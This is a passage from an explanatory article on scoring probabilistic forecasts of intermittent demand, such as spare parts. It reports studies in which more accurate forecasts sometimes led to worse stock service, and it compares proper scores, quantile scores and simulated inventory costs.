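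Suppose demand follows a normal distribution and a forecaster gets the mean right but the standard deviation wrong. Reporting half the true standard deviation worsens the expected log score by 0.81, while reporting twice the true value worsens it by only 0.32. For the CRPS, with a true standard deviation of 1, the losses are 0.05 and 0.09. Both expected scores are best for the true distribution, but the log score penalises the forecast that is too narrow more heavily, whereas the CRPS does the opposite. For a planner who fears shortages, a forecast that is too narrow is usually the more serious mistake, so a good CRPS alone is not enough reassurance.

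### When a point metric is a fair proxy

RMSSE is a reasonable substitute for a distributional score when the candidates differ only in their means. For example, if a forecaster is choosing a smoothing constant for a negative binomial model and keeps the variance-to-mean ratio fixed at a suitable value, a better estimate of the mean will generally give better quantiles too. The forecaster cannot use RMSSE to choose that ratio or the shape of the distribution.

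RMSSE can also help shortlist methods for items that sell in most periods, if the target quantile is not too high. On the Auto dataset, where 22% of values are zero, RMSSE had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the scores for quantiles up to 83.5%. The 83.5% quantile is the right stock level in the simple shelf problem when a shortage costs about five times as much as a leftover. For higher targets, the forecaster should score the target quantile itself and use as many series and test periods as possible, because large demands are rare.

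MASE is a poor proxy for distributional scores on items with no demand in more than half of all periods, as the ties on the RAF data show.

Even RMSSE can hide an error in the mean that matters over a long lead time. If a forecast for the example item is 0.2 units a day too low, its RMSSE is only about 0.9% worse than that of the true mean, but its 28-day total is 5.6 units too low. Reporting the average signed error as well would reveal this bias. The quantile scores in the *fable.intermittent* benchmark don't solve the problem because they also assess each period separately, so the benchmark's rankings may differ from rankings based on lead-time demand.

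## Do better scores lead to better stock decisions?

A better forecast score helps a business only if it leads to better orders. That depends on which score improved and on the rule that turns forecasts into orders.

### How a forecast sets the stock level

A common rule is the order-up-to policy. At each review, the planner adds the stock on hand to the units on order, then orders enough to bring the total to a target level S. The next order can go out only at the next review and then takes the lead time to arrive, so S must cover demand over the lead time L plus the review period R. If a shop reviews the example item every day and its supplier takes five days to deliver, S must cover six days of demand.

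The textbook formula for S assumes a bell curve:

S = μ(L + R) + zσ√(L + R)

Here μ is the forecast mean per period, σ is the standard deviation of demand around it, and z is a safety factor, such as 1.64 for a 95% target. For the example item, this gives 5.1 + 1.64 × 3.57, or about 11 units. A planner with a full forecast distribution can instead set S at the matching quantile of total demand over the six days.

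| Target | Bell-curve formula, rounded up | Quantile of six-day demand |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 11 | 12 |
| 99% | 14 | 15 |

The formula stocks one unit too many at the 80% target and one too few at 95% and 99%. These errors are small because the formula uses the item's true mean and standard deviation. In a real forecast, error in the mean accumulates over L + R periods and can matter much more.

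### Three measures of service

The cycle service level is the share of replenishment cycles without a shortage, and a quantile of demand aims directly at it. The fill rate is the share of demanded units that the shop supplies from stock. For intermittent demand, the two can be far apart. These are the figures for the example item if the shop fills its shelf to a fixed level every morning:

| Units on the shelf | Days without a shortage | Fill rate |
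|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 47% |
| 2 | 90% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

An empty shelf avoids a shortage on 60% of days because no customer comes.

The complete-order fill rate is the share of customer orders that the supplier can fill completely. It suits spare parts, because a workshop that needs five parts for a repair cannot finish with four. It is also demanding, because if each part is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 77% of five-part orders are complete.

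### More accurate methods, fewer complete orders

In their September 2026 comparison of 38 forecasting methods, Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real orders for a logistics company's spare parts, with a six-month lead time and monthly reviews. They put every method's forecasts into the bell-curve formula with the same safety factor. They measured service by whether each order was filled completely, and an order that the stock could not fill completely counted as a failure and used up no stock.

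At an 80% target, methods with lower errors tended to complete fewer orders. The rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.555 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.26), and it was negative at every target from 70% to 95%. Several of the 38 methods were near-duplicates, but keeping only one from each of eight classes strengthened the correlation to −0.88.

The other datasets have no records of multi-part orders, so for these Chin and colleagues measured the share of months with demand in which the stock covered all of it. On this measure, the correlation was −0.58 for the company's parts, −0.173 for a sample of RAF parts and +0.359 for 250 M5 products with monthly sales. Only about 5% of the M5 months in the test had no sales, so the reversal may be limited to sparse demand. But sparsity does not fully explain the reversal, because subsets of the company's parts chosen to match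 the RAF data still had correlations between −0.42 and −0.47.

### Hidden safety stock

A forecast with a lower error can lead to more shortages. Suppose two forecasters estimate the example item's total demand over six days, which averages 5.1 units. One forecasts 4 and the other 6, and the shop adds a safety stock of 5.9 units to each forecast.

| Forecast total | Mean absolute error | Stock level S | Chance of no shortage | 95% quantile score of S |
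|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.80 | 10 | 92% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 3.06 | 12 | 96% | 0.45 |

The forecast of 4 has the lower absolute error because it is the median, but it leads to a shortage twice as often. The forecast of 6 is too high on average, and the excess acts as extra safety stock.

The same thing happened with the company's parts. In the sample where TimesFM underestimated 12 months of demand by 8.3 units per part, Croston's method overestimated it by 8.9. Over the seven months that S had to cover, the two forecasts differ by about ten units per part, before any difference in safety stock. More than half of Croston's absolute error came from months without demand. Those errors worsened its accuracy score, but the extra stock was available when a large order came.

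The extra stock costs money. The table gives each method's average stock relative to that of a forecast that repeats the last value:

| Method | MASE | Relative stock | Complete orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 0.96 | 56% |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 0.90 | 0.54 | 57% |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 0.37 | 54% |
| Last value | 1.15 | 1.00 | 63% |
| TSB | 1.51 | 1.22 | 79% |
| Moirai | 3.32 | 1.38 | 72% |
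| Croston | 3.38 | 1.42 | 86% |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 1.49 | 91% |

Across the eleven methods for which the paper reports both figures, the rank correlation between stock and complete orders is 0.94. Most of the differences in service therefore seem to come from the amount of stock. How the stock was divided between parts also mattered, since Moirai led to more stock than TSB but fewer complete orders.

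Chin and colleagues isolated the effect of bias by multiplying TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by a constant and leaving σ unchanged. With unscaled forecasts, the stock fully covered demand in 64% of the months that had any. Multiplying by 0.75 gave the lowest error but reduced that share to 59%. Multiplying by 1.39 removed nearly all the bias and raised the share to 68%, but required 76% more stock. Doubling the forecasts raised it to only 72% and required about three times the original stock.

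Chin and colleagues' change to Chronos-2's normalisation also raised service. The model normally subtracts an item's average from its history and divides by the standard deviation. For sparse parts, zeros pull that average far below a typical order. The median part averaged 0.47 units a month, while the median for months with demand was 2.10. They calculated both statistics from months with demand only, which required no retraining.

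The error rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but the average underestimate of six-month demand fell from 2.5 units to 0.1. At a 90% target, stock fully covered demand in 92.0% of the months that had any, up from 77.5%. The share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%, about the same as for a forecast that repeats the last value. Some of the gain may come from larger safety stocks, because the change also affects the spread of the forecasts.

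### How far the reversal holds

The usual MASE divides by errors on past data, but the study's version divides by the test-period error of a three-month average. If that average was exactly right, the study uses the unscaled error. This happens whenever a part has no demand from three months before the forecast to six months after it. Any positive forecast then increases the score, so the measure penalizes methods like Croston's especially heavily. Basing the divisor on one or 12 months instead of three hardly changed the ranking, but the paper gives no correlation for the usual MASE.

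The shared safety factor matters more. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety factor that minimised its own costs, the correlation halved to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). With the factor that maximised each method's service, it was −0.38 (p = 0.02). A company that tunes its safety factors therefore has much less reason to avoid accurate methods. But even with the largest factor tested, two accurate methods, TimesFM and the weighted moving average, completed only 57% to 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast too high completed 97% to 98%.

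Replacing the bell-curve formula with a quantile of each method's own lead-time distribution strengthened the reversal, from −0.59 to −0.70 on the per-part measure. But the accuracy ranking still came from point forecasts, and a method that tends to forecast low will usually have low quantiles too, so this result is not evidence against using distributions.

Another of their tests shows how a quantile policy can fail. With a hurdle model, the 70% quantile was zero for 61% of parts, so the policy stocked none of those parts. The policy may have used quantiles for single months. A part with demand in one month out of four has no demand in 75% of months, so its 70% quantile for a single month is zero. But it has only a 13% chance of going seven months without demand, so its 70% quantile for the whole period would be above zero.

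The study's main limitation is that it correlates accuracy with service alone. A method that doubled all its forecasts would probably rise in the service ranking, however much the extra stock cost. A fairer comparison would measure service at equal stock, as Syntetos and colleagues did when they tested bootstrapping against smoothing.

### Would a proper score remove the reversal?

Chin and colleagues ranked accuracy only by MASE, so they did not test whether a proper score would remove the mismatch between forecast accuracy and stock performance. A proper score does remove it in the six-day example, where the 95% quantile score is better for a stock level of 12 than for 10.

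For the shelf-stocking problem, agreement is certain. With a cost of c per leftover and b per shortage, the cost of stocking q units equals

(b + c) × quantile score of q at level b/(b + c).

Ranking forecasts by this quantile score is therefore the same as ranking them by cost. A score of the whole distribution may rank them differently, because it also depends on accuracy at quantile levels the planner does not use.

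Two studies of forecast combination show how large the disagreement can be. A combination takes a weighted average of the probabilities from several forecasts. For the example item, the 99% quantile is 4 under the earlier Poisson forecast and 7 under the negative binomial forecast. Averaging the two distributions with equal weights gives a 99% quantile of 5.

In their 2023 study, Wang and colleagues combined nine methods on 28,903 M5 series. They chose the weights using 28 days of sales and tested the results on the next 28. Each day's stock was a quantile of the forecast, with nothing carried over, so their simulated cost is a quantile score multiplied by a constant. The table shows costs per unit sold, where holding one unit for a day costs 1:

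| Method | Log score | RPS | Cost, 80% target | Cost, 90% target | Cost, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov bootstrap | 3.0 | 1.35 | 1.765 | 2.505 | 3.315 |
| Smoothing, Poisson | 7.4 | 1.14 | 1.551 | 2.260 | 3.112 |
| ETS | 8.4 | 1.03 | 1.556 | 2.174 | 2.891 |
| Combination, equal weights | 1.7 | 1.12 | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Combination, best past RPS | 1.8 | 1.01 | 1.550 | 2.194 | 2.909 |
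| Combination, lowest past cost | 1.9–2.2 | 1.12–1.13 | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |

The equal-weight combination had lower costs than all nine individual methods at every target. Choosing weights by past cost saved only another 0.3% to 1.3%. Choosing them by past RPS improved the RPS by 10% but raised costs by 1% to 2%. Equal weights are a sensible default for a retailer unsure which method to trust.

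Across the nine individual methods, the two proper scores were related to cost in opposite directions. The rank correlation between RPS and cost was between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the target, so methods with a better RPS tended to be cheaper. For the log score, it was between −0.67 and −0.78, so methods with a better log score tended to cost more. This is probably because Wang and colleagues built each distribution from 99 quantiles, which left no probability for demand above the highest one. The log scores then depend heavily on how the evaluation treats outcomes with zero probability.

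The second study, by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, used the same kind of stock simulation on the RAF parts. It compared four individual models and five combinations, including these:

| Method | RPS | Cost, 80% target | Cost, 90% target | Cost, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov bootstrap | 1.81 | 30.8 | 73.5 | 137.6 |
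| Interval bootstrap | 1.76 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 161.3 |
| Smoothing, Poisson | 2.04 | 37.8 | 72.1 | 135.1 |
| Smoothing, negative binomial | 1.80 | 31.5 | 70.9 | 136.8 |
| Combination, equal weights | 1.68 | 35.5 | 73.1 | 132.7 |
| Combination, best past RPS | 1.54 | 36.2 | 73.8 | 132.5 |

The combination with the best RPS had the second-highest cost at the 80% target and the lowest at 95%. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between RPS and cost was −0.18 at the 80% target, −0.43 at 90% and 0.67 at 95%. Nine methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the results show that methods with better scores can have higher costs, even when the score is proper and covers the whole distribution.

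At the 80% target, the Markov bootstrap had the lowest cost because it led to the least stock. The RAF data are so sparse that the 80% quantile is zero for most parts, which makes it cheapest to hold almost no stock. A planner with an 80% target would have learned more from the 80% quantile score than from the RPS.

Both studies left out 1,587 M5 products that had no sales in the weeks used to choose the weights. Products that return to sale after a long gap are among the hardest to stock, so the published costs may be lower than a real shop would face.

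### Judging forecasts by simulated cost

Since a forecast with a better score can still lead to higher costs, some researchers prefer to judge forecasts by simulating the orders they would produce. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) also trains the forecasting model on the simulated results. It argues that errors can compound when forecasting and stock planning are separate steps.

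In simulations, forecasts with the same accuracy score can lead to different inventory costs. In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated demand for truck parts in 48 scenarios, with costs for storage, rush orders and poor service. Two tree-based methods, random forests and XGBoost, had the same mean absolute error of 0.43, but XGBoost's total cost was 9% higher. Croston's method had the lowest cost of the seven methods, despite a higher error of 0.52. Within scenarios, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for absolute error and −0.06 for root mean squared error, so accuracy barely predicted cost. The researchers had tuned every method to minimise absolute error, which may have pushed some forecasts too low.

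Costs also affect how much accuracy matters. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated several order-up-to policies on the M5 data using quantile forecasts. Accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding a unit was similar to or higher than the cost of a lost sale. When lost sales cost more than holding stock, the most accurate method did not always give the best inventory performance, especially for intermittent products with short lead times and review periods. This fits the shelf-stocking rule, in which higher shortage costs call for a higher quantile.

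Chin and colleagues found that lead time had the opposite effect. Their negative correlation strengthened from −0.47 to −0.61 as the horizon lengthened from one to 12 months. The two results may reflect different errors. As demand adds up over more periods, errors in the distribution's shape matter less and bias in its mean matters more.

The main objection to simulated cost is that it depends on the assumed ordering policy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) tested seven methods on part of the M5 data and found that cost and accuracy largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between cost and root mean squared error. But the simulated shop ordered exactly the point forecast, with no safety stock, and met only 53% to 63% of demand. Because a shortage cost five times as much as a leftover, it should have stocked the 83% quantile of demand. The ranking therefore applies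 to a policy that a shop with those costs should not use.

A simulated cost also depends on the ordering rule, so it doesn't measure forecast quality alone. In the VN2 competition, teams placed weekly orders for 599 combinations of shop and product, and the lowest total cost won. Each lost sale cost 1 and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry, which fed point forecasts from boosted trees into a rule that balanced the two costs. We can't tell from the final ranking how much of the win came from the forecasts, and the ranking is based on only six rounds of orders.

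Improving the ordering rule may well be more valuable than improving the forecast. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found that more accurate forecasts generally reduced costs on the M5 data, but optimising the stock policy could save more.

A company that knows its costs and ordering rule should use them to simulate stock decisions before choosing a forecasting method. For a published benchmark, quantile scores of total demand over the lead time and review period are more widely useful, because readers can pick the quantile level that matches their own costs. These scores also do not depend on starting stock or on what happens to unfilled orders.

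Uncertainty about costs matters less than uncertainty about the policy. In the 2026 combination study, Wang and colleagues changed the assumed shortage cost by up to 20% on the M5 data, and the ranking of methods stayed largely the same. An evaluator can also report the cost ratio at which the ranking would change. In the SPEC example from Martin and colleagues, model A is cheaper than model B unless storing a unit costs more than nine times as much as keeping a customer waiting for one.
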